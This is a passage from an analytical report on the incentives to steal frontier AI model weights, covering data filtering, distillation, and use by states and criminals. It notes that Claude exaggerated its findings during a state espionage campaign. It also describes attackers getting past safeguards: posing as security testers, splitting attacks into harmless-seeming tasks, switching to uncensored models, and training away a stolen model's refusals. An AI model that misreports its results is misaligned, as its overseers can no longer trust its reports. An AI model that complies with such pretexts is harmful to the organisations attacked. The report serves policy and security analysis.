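Those 300 million tokens would be a lot of text for an amateur to collect, but training on them takes little computing. As a rule of thumb, each token takes about six operations per weight, so fine-tuning a model of this size on that much text takes less than a day on one H100 chip. A government could collect and train on much more text. The models were also about 400 times smaller than Kimi K3, and Casper himself calls the work a proof of concept.

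Filtering has a more basic limit, because it removes facts but leaves the ability to reason about them. When the researchers supplied the missing information along with a question, as a search tool might, the filtered models could use it. A second defence, which disrupts the model's internal processing when a harmful subject comes up, helped somewhat. No defence the researchers tried withstood fine-tuning and supplied documents together. Filtering therefore probably hinders a novice, who doesn't know what to look for, much more than a trained biologist.

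Results elsewhere are mixed. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) notes that OpenAI's study of gpt-oss found one version of filtering ineffective. According to Princeton CITP's *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*, harmful knowledge can survive filtering in a model's inner layers, where common techniques can recover it. That paper covers specialised biology models, so its findings may not apply to chatbots.

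Casper and colleagues think that filtering lasts when a developer removes material on a whole scientific field, but not when it removes only a niche topic. That would be a problem for *BioTIER*, in which Marshall and colleagues propose leaving only a narrow set of the most dangerous subjects out of training and keeping the rest of biology, including some risky research, for people who need it. If narrow filtering doesn't last, a developer has to choose between a model that is worse at biology and one whose missing knowledge a determined user can restore. A company that competes on test scores may not want the model that is worse at biology.

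Filtering may be easier in biology than in hacking. Casper and colleagues say it is unclear whether filtering can separate the skills of attacking computers from those of defending them, because the two overlap so much. A model without detailed knowledge of dangerous pathogens, however, would still be useful to most customers.

### What filtering would do to the value of theft

Suppose that open-weight developers thoroughly filtered biological weapons knowledge out of their training data, while closed developers left it in and relied on monitoring and outside checks. A stolen closed model would then have knowledge that no open-weight model had, even if open-weight models scored just as well on general tests. Even if open-weight models improved in other ways, this advantage would last until someone restored the missing knowledge or published a capable model trained on unfiltered data, which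 might take years. A six-month lead in general ability could therefore be a poor guide to the value of stealing the closed model.

The second half of this supposition looks fairly accurate. Marshall and colleagues report that Anthropic guards Claude Opus 4.8 more strictly because the model could plausibly help people with basic technical training pursue known biological weapons. Anthropic also thinks that Opus 4.8 without its safeguards would probably be at least as capable in this area as Opus 4.7. Someone who stole the weights would get this capability, since it is still in them.

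The first half is much more doubtful. If Z.ai had removed a lot of dangerous biology from GLM-5.2's training data, SaferAI would presumably have found the model further behind. Casper and colleagues complain that developers often release models without documenting how much data they filtered, so outsiders can't easily check.

Closed developers could filter their training data too, which would leave less for a thief to take even after a successful break-in. They would lose some scientific customers, but they could limit that loss by training a filtered model for the public and an unfiltered one for vetted researchers. Only the unfiltered model would then need the strictest security, and fewer employees and computers would have to handle it.

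### From test scores to a laboratory

All of this assumes that a higher score on a biology test means more help with a weapon, which researchers dispute. According to Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, automatically graded question sets made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological risk evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. These sets make it easy to compare models, but they don't test laboratory work. SecureBio accepts that harm in biology requires materials, equipment and physical work, so it expects no single clear threshold of danger like the one Mythos Preview crossed in hacking.

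Marshall and colleagues describe a randomised trial that tested novices in a real laboratory, with and without help from models available in mid-2025. The models made no statistically significant difference overall, though there were signs that they helped with some steps.

That result is weaker evidence of safety than it sounds, because so few people in either group finished the whole procedure. If 4 out of 80 people succeeded without AI and 8 out of 80 with it, for example, the success rate with AI would be double, but the difference could still be due to chance. The trial does suggest that models which beat most virologists on written tests didn't turn beginners into competent laboratory workers.

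AISI found a larger effect on planning, an earlier stage of the work. Non-experts were almost five times as likely to write a feasible plan for a difficult virology procedure with AI as with the internet alone, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*. *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*, a talk by a member of SecureBio's AI team, reports that the team has confirmed in a laboratory that AI-written instructions can work. These findings are consistent with the trial, since a beginner may have a sound plan and still be unable to carry it out. They suggest that a model helps most with planning and practical skill remains an obstacle.

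Both the trial and AISI's comparison measured what AI adds to ordinary resources. To measure what theft adds, researchers would have to give one group a good open-weight model and another group a better closed model without its safeguards. If practical skill is the main obstacle, the two groups might do equally well, and a model's few extra points on a virology test would make little difference to a beginner. An experienced team might gain more. SecureBio's specialists spent about 22 hours questioning GPT-5.5 and thought it might help experts choose research directions and find where a project was likely to get stuck, even though it withheld most practical details.

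## Distillation as a substitute for stealing weights

A company with good engineers can copy some of a closed model's abilities through distillation, by sending questions to the paid service and training its own model on the answers. The more it can copy this way, the less it gains by stealing the weights.

### Two ways to learn from a stronger model

Researchers call the stronger model the teacher and the weaker one the student. In the original method, which Hinton, Vinyals and Dean described in 2015, the student learns to match the teacher's probability for every possible next token. Suppose that at some point in a text the teacher gives token v the probability P(v) and the student gives it Q(v). Training adjusts the student's weights to reduce this sum, which is zero only when the two models agree everywhere:

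matching loss = sum, over all positions and all tokens v, of P(v) × log(P(v) / Q(v))

In the other method, the teacher writes out answers and the student learns to predict them. If y is the token that the teacher wrote at a given position, training reduces what *OPMD* (2026) calls the negative log-likelihood of the teacher's responses:

sampled-answer loss = −(sum, over all positions, of log Q(y))

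Suppose the teacher gives the only three possible tokens at some position probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10%, and the student gives them 40%, 40% and 20%. The matching loss is about 0.18, and comparing the two sets of probabilities shows the student's error on each token. A sampled answer usually shows only that the teacher produced the first token, for a loss of 0.92. It doesn't reveal that the teacher gave the second token twice the probability of the third. Over many samples, this loss averages 0.99, which is the matching loss plus 0.80. The 0.80 depends only on the teacher, so on average both methods push the student in the same direction. Sampled answers carry the same information with more noise, which a copier can offset by collecting more of them.

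The first method requires the teacher's weights or a service that reveals its probabilities. Nathan Lambert, who worked on the open model Olmo 3, writes in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that closed services don't reveal enough for this. The second method requires only a service. *DistillGuard* (2026) points out that the copier doesn't need to know the teacher's architecture and can use standard fine-tuning tools.

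In a newer form, on-policy distillation, the student writes the answer and the teacher grades each token using its own probabilities. This helps because a student trained only on the teacher's text never learns to recover from its own mistakes. *Bridging Reasoning Trajectories in On-Policy Distillation via Near-Future Guidance* (2026) describes a typical combination. A model with 4 billion weights was first trained on 20,000 solutions by a 30-billion-weight teacher, using both losses. It then wrote four answers to each of 50,000 new questions, and the teacher graded them. Like the first stage, the second requires the teacher's probabilities, but for text the student wrote.

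### What a student can learn from answers alone

Copying worked early on for narrow tasks. *DistillGuard* cites a 2020 study by Krishna and colleagues, who queried small models built to classify text or answer questions and trained copies that did almost as well.

Copying a general chatbot was harder. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues trained open models with up to 13 billion weights on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters judged about 70% of the copies' replies to be at least as good as ChatGPT's. But on tests of knowledge and reasoning, the copies closed little or none of the gap between their base models and ChatGPT, except on tasks that the copied answers covered well. They picked up ChatGPT's confident, well-organised style but not its accuracy. Starting with a better base model helped much more than training on additional ChatGPT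 answers.

DeepSeek got much better results in January 2025, when it trained six existing open-weight models on its 800,000 R1 samples and tested them on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition.

| Model | Weights | AIME 2024 score |
|---|---|---|
| Distilled Qwen | 1.5 billion | 28.9% |
| Distilled Qwen | 7 billion | 55.5% |
| Distilled Llama | 8 billion | 50.4% |
| Distilled Qwen | 14 billion | 69.7% |
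| Distilled Qwen | 32 billion | 72.6% |
| Distilled Llama | 70 billion | 70.0% |
| R1, the teacher | 671 billion | 79.8% |

The 14-billion-weight student beat OpenAI's o1-mini, which scored 63.6%. DeepSeek also trained the 32-billion-weight Qwen model by trial and error, without R1's examples, and it reached only 47.0%. A model of that size learned far more from good examples than from practicing on its own. The smallest student learned much less from the same samples, so how well distillation works also depends on the student.

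DeepSeek owned R1 and could have trained other models to match its probabilities, but it used only R1's written output. An outsider could therefore have done the same through a service that displayed the model's full reasoning. Developers of closed models generally hide that reasoning, and in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* (summer 2026), Lambert says answers without it would be very hard to train on.

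The two results are compatible. The 2023 copies learned from short answers on every subject, while the R1 students learned from long worked solutions, mostly in subjects where a program can check the answer. The R1 students also started from better base models. A distiller can therefore expect to copy a well-defined skill much more easily than a model's general knowledge.

### The charges and the replies

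OpenAI made the first prominent accusation soon after R1 came out. According to Lambert, it accused DeepSeek of taking o1's hidden reasoning. In the expanded version of its R1 paper, DeepSeek said the web pages it had collected contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, but that it hadn't deliberately added any in the last phase of V3's pretraining. That doesn't rule out using them in later training, though DeepSeek's first trial-and-error experiment used no written examples. Copying from o1 may have helped DeepSeek, but it can't fully explain R1.

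Lawfare reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each said in February 2026 that distillers had targeted them, and that Google cited an attack involving 100,000 queries to Gemini. Anthropic gave the most detail in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), where it accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (Freifeld, 2026) reports that in June Anthropic accused Alibaba of a larger campaign, which used almost 25,000 accounts between April 22 and June 5.

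Lambert guessed that each exchange in the February figures might contain 10,000 to 25,000 tokens. The last column applies that guess to all four companies.

| Company | Anthropic's charge | Exchanges with Claude | Possible tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | February 2026 | Over 150,000 | 1.5 to 4 billion |
| Moonshot | February 2026 | Over 3.4 million | 34 to 85 billion |
| MiniMax | February 2026 | Over 13 million | 130 to 325 billion |
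| Alibaba | June 2026 | Over 28.8 million | 290 to 720 billion |

For comparison, the data set used to fine-tune Olmo 3 contained 20 billion tokens. Lambert thinks the two larger February campaigns could have meaningfully improved a model, but that DeepSeek's would have a negligible effect on its next model. He may be underrating small data sets, since DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges are nearly a fifth as many as the samples that made the R1 students so good at mathematics. But nobody outside the companies knows how many of the answers they used. Lambert adds that a teacher's answers sometimes make a student worse.

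On April 23, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios sent federal agencies a memo about "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to copy American models (Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026)). The Chinese embassy called the claim "pure slander" (PC Gamer's *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate industrial-scale campaigns*). Kratsios thought the copies couldn't replicate the originals' full capabilities (Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026)).

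On July 22, six days after Moonshot announced Kimi K3, Kratsios wrote that the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable to develop the model, according to SiliconANGLE's *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI* (2026). China's commerce ministry replied five days later in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026), saying that the American threats of sanctions lacked evidence and any legal basis, and that many American companies had distilled Chinese models.

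*US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) describes prominent American developers that build products on Chinese models. This differs legally from Chinese labs distilling American models, because DeepSeek invited everyone to distil R1, while Anthropic and OpenAI restrict the use of their models' outputs to build competitors.

The most detailed government accusation is in the joint advisory that the NSA, the FBI and CISA issued on September 8. It names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies accused Z.ai, for example, of taking billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus by mid-year, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. They called distillation "the core, not merely a supplement" of how these companies build models. They also said distilled data is among the costs that DeepSeek's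 $5.6 million figure leaves out.

The agencies thought the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness" (Defense One, *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn*, 2026), which is a weaker charge than government direction. A spokesman for the Chinese embassy called the allegations a deliberate attack on China's AI development. None of the six companies answered The Next Web's requests for comment.

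### How much of the catching up it explains

*China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a November Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job notices and other documents and found that distillation had spread from university experiments into ordinary industrial use. In one early project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University turned about 5,000 answers from o1 into 10,750 bilingual training examples for an Alibaba model. An American official told Reuters that Washington thinks large-scale distillation is the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was only one factor, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

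The technical arguments mostly favour the second view. *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be* (2026), by a researcher at the AI company Zyphra, explains that developers use copied answers mainly to get a model started. The large gains come later, from trial-and-error practice like R1's, where another model's answers are of little use. The essay likens buying answers from Claude to paying human experts to write out solutions, as American companies do, and says Claude's main attraction is that it is much cheaper. Zyphra distils too, so its researcher has a reason to play the practice down, but R1's training supports the argument.

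According to third-party research notes on Kimi K3, Moonshot fine-tuned the model, trained nine specialist versions by trial and error, and then distilled them into one model. Most of the distillation in that recipe uses Moonshot's own models as teachers.

The timing also casts doubt on the charge about Fable, because Moonshot announced K3 only 37 days after Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public. Lambert thinks that Fable 5 "likely had no impact" as a teacher for K3. Zvi Mowshowitz disagrees in *On Kimi K3, its capabilities and related discontents*. He says that distillation from Claude, probably largely from Fable, clearly contributed to K3 but is nowhere near the full explanation. Five weeks is long enough to collect answers and fine-tune on them, but far too short to build most of a model with 2.8 trillion weights. Kratsios could be right that Moonshot used Fable even if K3 would have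 been nearly as good without it.

Still, the accused companies evidently thought Claude's answers were worth considerable effort to obtain. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. Lambert accepts that a few answers from a leading model can help a lot when a developer starts work on a subject for which it has no data of its own.

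Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts that losing access would be a temporary setback, worse for independent companies than for large ones with their own data. That seems about right. Distillation probably shortens the lag by a few weeks or months in the subjects where a developer uses it, but nobody has measured this, and Lambert doubts that it would be easy to measure.

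### Kimi K3 and the blocked answers

A service's filters limit what a distiller can collect. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests this as a reason K3 did so much worse at building exploits than expected from its general scores. Anthropic's filters block advanced requests about attacking computers, so a collection of Claude's answers would contain plenty of ordinary programming but very little advanced material on attacks.

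Other evidence about open-weight models fits this idea. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* reports that the security company Graphistry found GLM-5.2 about as good as leading American models at investigating attacks. Graphistry suspected that Z.ai had distilled it from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Z.ai didn't respond to Axios. GLM-5.2 was nevertheless even worse than K3 at building exploits. Distillation from models whose filters allow defensive work and block attacks would produce this pattern. But building exploits is also harder than investigating attacks, so a weaker model might show the same pattern without distillation.

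Mowshowitz finds the idea interesting but points out that hacking and ordinary programming are largely the same skill, so much of what K3 learned about one should carry over to the other. He also thinks K3's pretraining is further behind than its later training. If so, the exploit tests may simply have exposed a weakness that easier tests missed. Results also vary between hacking tests, and K3 scored about as well as GPT-5.5 on a private one called DeepSec.

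Mowshowitz reports that K3 beat Claude Opus and GPT-5.5 on GeneBench-Pro, a test of judgement in computational biology, even though Fable refused most of the questions. If K3 were weak wherever Claude refuses to answer, it should have done badly on this test. The result is rough evidence that Fable's filters don't generally explain K3's strengths and weaknesses, although Moonshot could have collected biology answers from other models.

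Moonshot's choice of what to train for probably matters more. Blocked answers may have left K3 without an easy start in this subject, but a developer that wants the skill can train for it, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3. Filters therefore delay the spread of a dangerous ability more than they prevent it, and stolen weights would be most useful to a distiller during that delay.

### Buying answers or breaking in

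For a developer that wants one well-defined skill, distillation is much cheaper than theft. At o1's price of $60 per million output tokens, 800,000 answers of 10,000 tokens each would have cost $480,000. The savings are smaller for a large campaign. Lambert estimated that Moonshot and MiniMax together might have collected 150 to 400 billion tokens, which would cost $9 million to $24 million at o1's price. The actual cost was probably lower, because services charge less for input than for output, but it could still approach RAND's figure of $10 million for a standard state operation.

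The distiller takes much less risk for the money, though. Each answer has some value by itself, while a failed break-in yields nothing. Distillation isn't illegal in general, and Osmonbekov (2026) notes that American export controls don't cover unauthorised distillation either. When American officials complained about distillation at a meeting in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials defended it as a standard technique. They said they were open to acting where it amounted to theft of intellectual property, but made no firm commitment. A break-in at an AI company would be much harder to defend as a standard technique.

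The distiller also gets a model it can sell under its own name or publish. A thief who did the same with stolen weights would be offering the owner's own file, which the owner might recognise. A distilled model has different weights and often a different architecture. It may sometimes call itself Claude, which Lambert takes as a sign of training on Claude's text, but so much of that text is now on the web that this is weak evidence of who collected it.

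Another advantage of stealing is that a distiller can learn only from models it can access. Anthropic said that Alibaba's campaign would help China reach Mythos Preview's level, but the campaign ended four days before the public could use any model of that class. Alibaba was presumably copying weaker models, whereas a thief inside Anthropic's systems could have taken Mythos Preview itself.

Distillation also takes longer than theft, since the developer has to collect the teacher's answers, filter them and train a student before it has a usable model. The student usually remains worse than its teacher, but not always. Lambert recalls a time when Anthropic's smaller Sonnet model was ahead of Opus, which he attributes largely to good distillation from Opus. That took skill and further training, and a company capable of it could probably build a decent model anyway.

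A model's owner can also interfere with distillation, but it has no way to monitor or alter the outputs of a stolen copy. Anthropic looks for patterns of distillation and says it is developing ways to make Claude's outputs less useful for it. The September advisory recommends that companies subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers without telling them. The Next Web objects that an innocent customer might get worse answers without knowing it.

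Finally, a distiller needs a capable student model and the chips to train it. Anthropic argues that large-scale distillation requires advanced chips, and the smallest R1 student was too limited to get strong results. A criminal group without its own engineers can't really choose between distilling and stealing. It benefits from distillation only when a developer publishes a distilled model.

### A stolen model as a teacher

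Distillation makes theft less attractive to a developer that wants the ordinary abilities of a model sold to the public. But it also gives a thief another use for stolen weights. The thief could use them as a teacher that nobody can switch off and whose reasoning is fully visible. After training away the refusals, the thief could also collect answers on subjects that the public service blocks. At RAND's figure of under half a cent per thousand tokens, generating 400 billion tokens would cost less than $2 million, though a very large model would probably cost more.

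The thief would also have the teacher's full probabilities, but recent experiments suggest that these help less than expected. In *Pistis Technical Report* (2026), a teacher scored 70.2% on a set of geometry problems. A student scored 65.4% after ordinary training on text it hadn't written and 65.7% after on-policy distillation, which used the teacher's probabilities. The difference is tiny and comes from a single test.

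Using a teacher from another company brings further difficulties. *MOPD* (2026) reports that training went smoothly when student and teacher came from the same original model, and that the combined student matched or beat its specialist teachers on most tests. With outside teachers, training became unstable and in one run collapsed after about 18 steps. *Nemotron-Labs-Diffusion-Uni* (2026) describes an early experiment in which a student learned less well from Kimi K2.6 than from a weaker model in its own family. Kimi's tokenizer and reasoning format differ from the student's.

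A thief with its own model would face the same mismatch. *OPMD* describes a partial workaround that trains small connecting layers so that the student can learn from the teacher's internal calculations without sharing its list of tokens. This requires the weights of both models. The thief could also fine-tune the stolen model directly and use it to teach a smaller copy. The two would match well, but the copy might carry traces of its origin.

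*Distilling the Shape of Uncertainty* (2026) gives a reason to think that a closed developer's model could still be a valuable teacher. Teachers with extra training after pretraining improved their students even on problems the teachers got wrong. Teachers trained by the same recipe as the student didn't help, even on problems they got right. Students apparently learn a way of working more than a set of correct answers, and that way of working is what a rival developer would most want from a company whose later training is better than its own.

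A developer that uses a stolen model to train its own could keep the benefit after the stolen model loses its lead. Suppose a developer is six months behind the frontier, and a stolen teacher helps it build a model that is only four months behind. If it then improves at its usual pace, it stays two months ahead of where it would have been. If it could have gained one of those months by paying for the closed model's answers, the theft added only one month.

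Distillation lowers the value of stealing a model that anyone can already use and raises the value of stealing one that outsiders cannot query, at least for a company able to train models. When the filters block an ability, stealing the weights is most valuable before other developers learn to train for that ability themselves. If American companies stopped distillation, Chinese developers would fall somewhat further behind, and those that had relied on it most would have more to gain from stealing weights.

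## How open-weight models change the motives of states, criminals and terrorists

Like rival developers, spies, criminals, terrorists and activists might want a stolen model, but their alternatives to theft differ. One would expect open-weight models to replace theft best for people who could never have stolen a model, and worst for governments that can break into an AI company and value a lead of a few months. The behaviour of attackers in 2025 and 2026 only partly supports this expectation. In most threat reports, attackers used ordinary closed models through accounts, rather than stolen or downloaded weights.

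### The hardware a thief would need

A trillion weights take up 2 terabytes at 16 bits each, and less at lower precision. Kimi K3's file averages between 4 and 5 bits per weight. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, some of which it needs for the text it is processing, and servers usually contain eight of these chips. The rents below assume $2 an hour per chip, the rate implied by Hyperstack's price for running Kimi K3.

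| Precision | Size of a trillion weights | H100 chips | Rent per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 2 terabytes | 32 | About $1,540 |
| 8 bits | 1 terabyte | 16 | About $770 |
| 4 bits | 0.5 terabytes | 8 | About $380 |

Sixteen chips would cost about $600,000 at the price of the hardware Moonshot recommends for Kimi K3. The leading closed models may well have several trillion weights, though their developers don't publish the sizes. A model with 5 trillion weights at 8 bits each would need about 80 chips, which would cost roughly $3 million.

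Many companies and universities own that many chips, and almost any government could pay for them. Export controls make them harder for Russia or Iran to buy, but smuggling in ten servers is much easier than smuggling the tens of thousands of chips that a leading developer uses.

Criminals could rent the chips needed to run stolen weights or use somebody else's. *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops* (Mitchell, 2026) describes an intruder who entered a company's cloud account through an exposed access token, switched on its AI services and applied for more graphics chips. A thief could try to run stolen weights this way, though uploading a terabyte to a victim's account might attract attention.

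### China and its laboratories

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group attacking about 30 organisations with Claude Code, its programming agent. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The targets included technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and the group broke into a handful of them.

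The operators told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences. They divided each attack into small jobs that each looked harmless. Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, from scanning networks to sorting the stolen data. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours, and a person then spent two to ten minutes reviewing and approving the work.

DeepSeek had published R1's weights almost eight months earlier, so the group could have run a Chinese model on its own machines, where no American company could watch. It used Claude anyway, and Anthropic spent the next ten days tracing the operation and banning its accounts. Presumably Claude was good enough, or convenient enough, to be worth the risk of getting caught. The group may also have used other models, which Anthropic could not observe.

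The campaign sent Claude several requests a second at its peak. At five requests a second and 20 seconds per answer, the model would have to handle 100 requests at once, which a few servers could probably do. A state that had stolen Claude could therefore have run the whole campaign privately on perhaps a million dollars' worth of hardware. The state would still have had to check the results, because Claude exaggerated its findings and sometimes reported passwords that didn't work.

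Other Chinese groups have worked to get accounts. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) described one that tried to use a script to register premium accounts and immediately cancel them. Another used software that pools many Claude, Gemini and OpenAI accounts behind a single connection. These methods are much cheaper than breaking into an AI company, and a group that gets banned loses only an account.

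But an account doesn't give a spy the most dangerous abilities. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic found no hacking with its Fable or Mythos models, which have stronger safeguards, and the report includes only one case of their misuse, for illicit distillation. An agency that wants what those safeguards block has to steal the weights or wait for an open-weight model to catch up. China has agencies in RAND's top classes of attacker and plenty of chips to run one stolen model.

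China has less to gain from simply using a stolen model because its government may be able to use Chinese laboratories' unreleased models. Suppose a closed model is 8 points ahead of the best open-weight model and 6 points ahead of the best unreleased Chinese model. If both alternatives improve by 2 points a month, the stolen model's lead, added up over the months until they catch up, is 9 point-months for China and 16 for a country that depends on downloads. On this measure alone, a country like Russia, which depends on downloads, has more reason to steal the model than China does.

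China could do more with stolen weights than Russia, Iran or North Korea could, because its developers could use them for distillation or to speed up their own research. The other three have no developers near the frontier, so they would gain mainly from using the stolen model while it was ahead of open-weight ones.

### What Linwei Ding took

The best-documented theft of AI secrets for Chinese companies involved technology for building AI supercomputers, not model weights. Between May 2022 and April 2023, the Google engineer Linwei Ding uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential material to a personal account. According to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, the pages described Google's own AI chips, its networking cards and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. While still at Google, Ding discussed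 becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese company and founded another. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. The Standard's *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* reports that the judge threw out the espionage convictions in August, finding too little evidence that Ding knew or intended that he would benefit China's government. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) quotes the judge as saying that nothing at the trial indicated that Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government. His sentence for the remaining counts was one day short of a year, according to Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer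 booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026).

The theft seems to have added very little. Prosecutors had documents about plans to copy and upgrade Google's platform, but Business Today's account mentions no working copy. Ding's lawyer told the jury that Ding "apparently intended to do stuff that he never actually did", according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026). The lawyer had reason to play down the theft, but 2,000 pages of designs are of limited use to a new company that can't manufacture the chips.

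Free models wouldn't have removed Ding's motive, because Kimi K3 doesn't come with instructions for building a supercomputer. The same is true of the hacker who, in early 2023, got into an online forum where OpenAI's staff discussed their work. ITPro's *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach* reports that the hacker took details of how the company designed its technology, but apparently no training data or algorithms. As free models improve, a country with good laboratories has less reason to steal weights and relatively more to steal the knowledge and equipment needed to build the next model.

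### Russia, Iran and North Korea

Russian groups use open or closed models depending on the task. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported in November that malware from APT28 used open-weight models on Hugging Face to write the Windows commands for collecting a victim's files. Language models can easily write such commands, so a stolen frontier model would have added almost nothing.

A Russian-speaking spy used Claude for a much larger operation. Anthropic says the evidence is consistent with public reports linking the operation to Midnight Blizzard, Microsoft's name for the group behind the SolarWinds break-in. The operation targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. AI agents checked whether security products had detected the malware and, if so, rewrote it until the products no longer recognised it. The spy also took more than 300,000 national identity records from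 a government technology authority in North Africa.

Few groups are better able to break into an AI company than the one that compromised SolarWinds. If Anthropic's attribution is correct, even these hackers found an ordinary account useful enough to risk Anthropic noticing them. They might still steal a model. They stole a complete software kit for a drone's vision system and spent several days taking it apart, presumably because they couldn't download an equivalent.

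North Korea's APT45 sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known software flaws and test ways to exploit them, according to Google Threat Intelligence Group. The only Iranian use Mitchell mentions is propaganda, such as inventing false personas and drafting narratives. An open-weight model can do nearly all of that, so Iranian propagandists would gain little from a stolen closed model.

Military work might be different. Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) compares Claude models with Kimi K3 on finding people and guiding simulated drones. In the drone tests, a model wrote flight software and used the results of each launch to revise its code before the next.

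| Test | Best Claude model | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Median error in locating a photograph | 37 km | 385 km |
| Photographs located to within 1 km | 23.7% | 16.7% |
| Median error in locating someone's home from a week of posts | 20.1 km | 26.4 km |
| Drone hits on a parked, brightly coloured car | 80% | 15% |
| Drone hits across all nine settings | 20% | 1.6% |

The gap between Kimi K3 and the best models is small for posts and very large for drones. For photographs, it depends on the measure. Kimi K3's median error is ten times as large, but it locates a photograph to within a kilometre about 70% as often, and that matters most to someone planning surveillance or an attack. In a test of matching social media accounts that belonged to the same person, Kimi K3 did about as well as the best models on easy and medium cases but fell behind when people had covered their tracks better. A government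 that monitors ordinary protesters would therefore gain little from stealing a closed model, though one that hunts trained agents might gain more.

Anthropic sells the better models in this comparison, and it tested the drones only in simulation. A country at war also has its own drone engineers, who could use Kimi K3 instead of a stolen model and would achieve more with it than the model does alone. Still, drone guidance looks like a job for which an army might want a closed model without its safeguards, especially since Anthropic's filters now block this kind of work.

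North Korea might steal a model to sell, perhaps for the $100 million or more that Banerjee suggested. But the FBI blamed North Korea for taking about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit in a single theft in 2025. Hackers who can do that have little reason to spend a year breaking into an AI company and then look for a buyer.

### Criminals and their accounts

Most criminals want cheap tools that nobody monitors, which downloaded models seem to offer, but in early 2026 few found them practical. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest January-February 2026* (2026) found forum users at all skill levels trying to run their own models to avoid bans and moderation. These users estimated that a good private setup would cost $5,000 to $50,000 and take 3 to 12 months to train, and they complained about made-up answers. One seller of hacking tools called local models "more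 of a burden than something productive".

These complaints reflect the limits of the hardware more than those of the best open-weight models of the time. The models that Check Point Research names, such as a 33-billion-weight version of WizardLM, were more than two years old and small enough for a home computer. An H100 chip costs $37,000, so $50,000 would buy only one. A stolen closed model would also need expensive hardware, so a criminal who finds a free model too much trouble to run is unlikely to want a stolen one that takes up a terabyte.

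Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026) reports that in July hackers were still more likely to use Claude and ChatGPT than open models, because open models required considerable skill and computing power. Transmit Security cites a CrowdStrike finding that criminal forums mentioned ChatGPT 550% more often than any other model. People mention products they don't use, but the difference is large. ITPro's *Google says hacker groups are using Gemini to augment attacks* describes a dark-web toolkit that its sellers advertised as tailor-made offensive AI, but that ran on free software and public models such as Gemini.

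Criminals also get past the safeguards on closed models fairly easily. Biasini (2026), in *Keep going, bro. You've got this!*, reports on logs that the security group Cisco Talos collected from attackers' computers. Most attackers claimed to have permission, and the model complied. One attacker whose request failed switched to an uncensored model, which completed the task. Check Point Research found forum users who thought that easy tricks were disappearing and that developers would eventually ban any account used to find new ones. Both accounts may be right, since a ban does little good if the attacker has already finished the malware.

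A ban matters even less to criminals who use stolen accounts. Anthropic's September 2026 report describes suspected affiliates of the extortion group ShinyHunters who took AI access keys from companies they had broken into. They used one key for about three weeks to attack other organisations at someone else's expense. Mitchell reports that the average price of stolen AI accounts more than doubled in 2026. If free models were good enough for most criminals, that price would probably have fallen.

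*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. About two-thirds of the users had sought help with malware, and 80% had used Claude Code. The share the researchers rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the period to 56% in the second, though better detection may explain part of the increase. According to Lawfare, a single hacker used Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to break into at least 14 companies.

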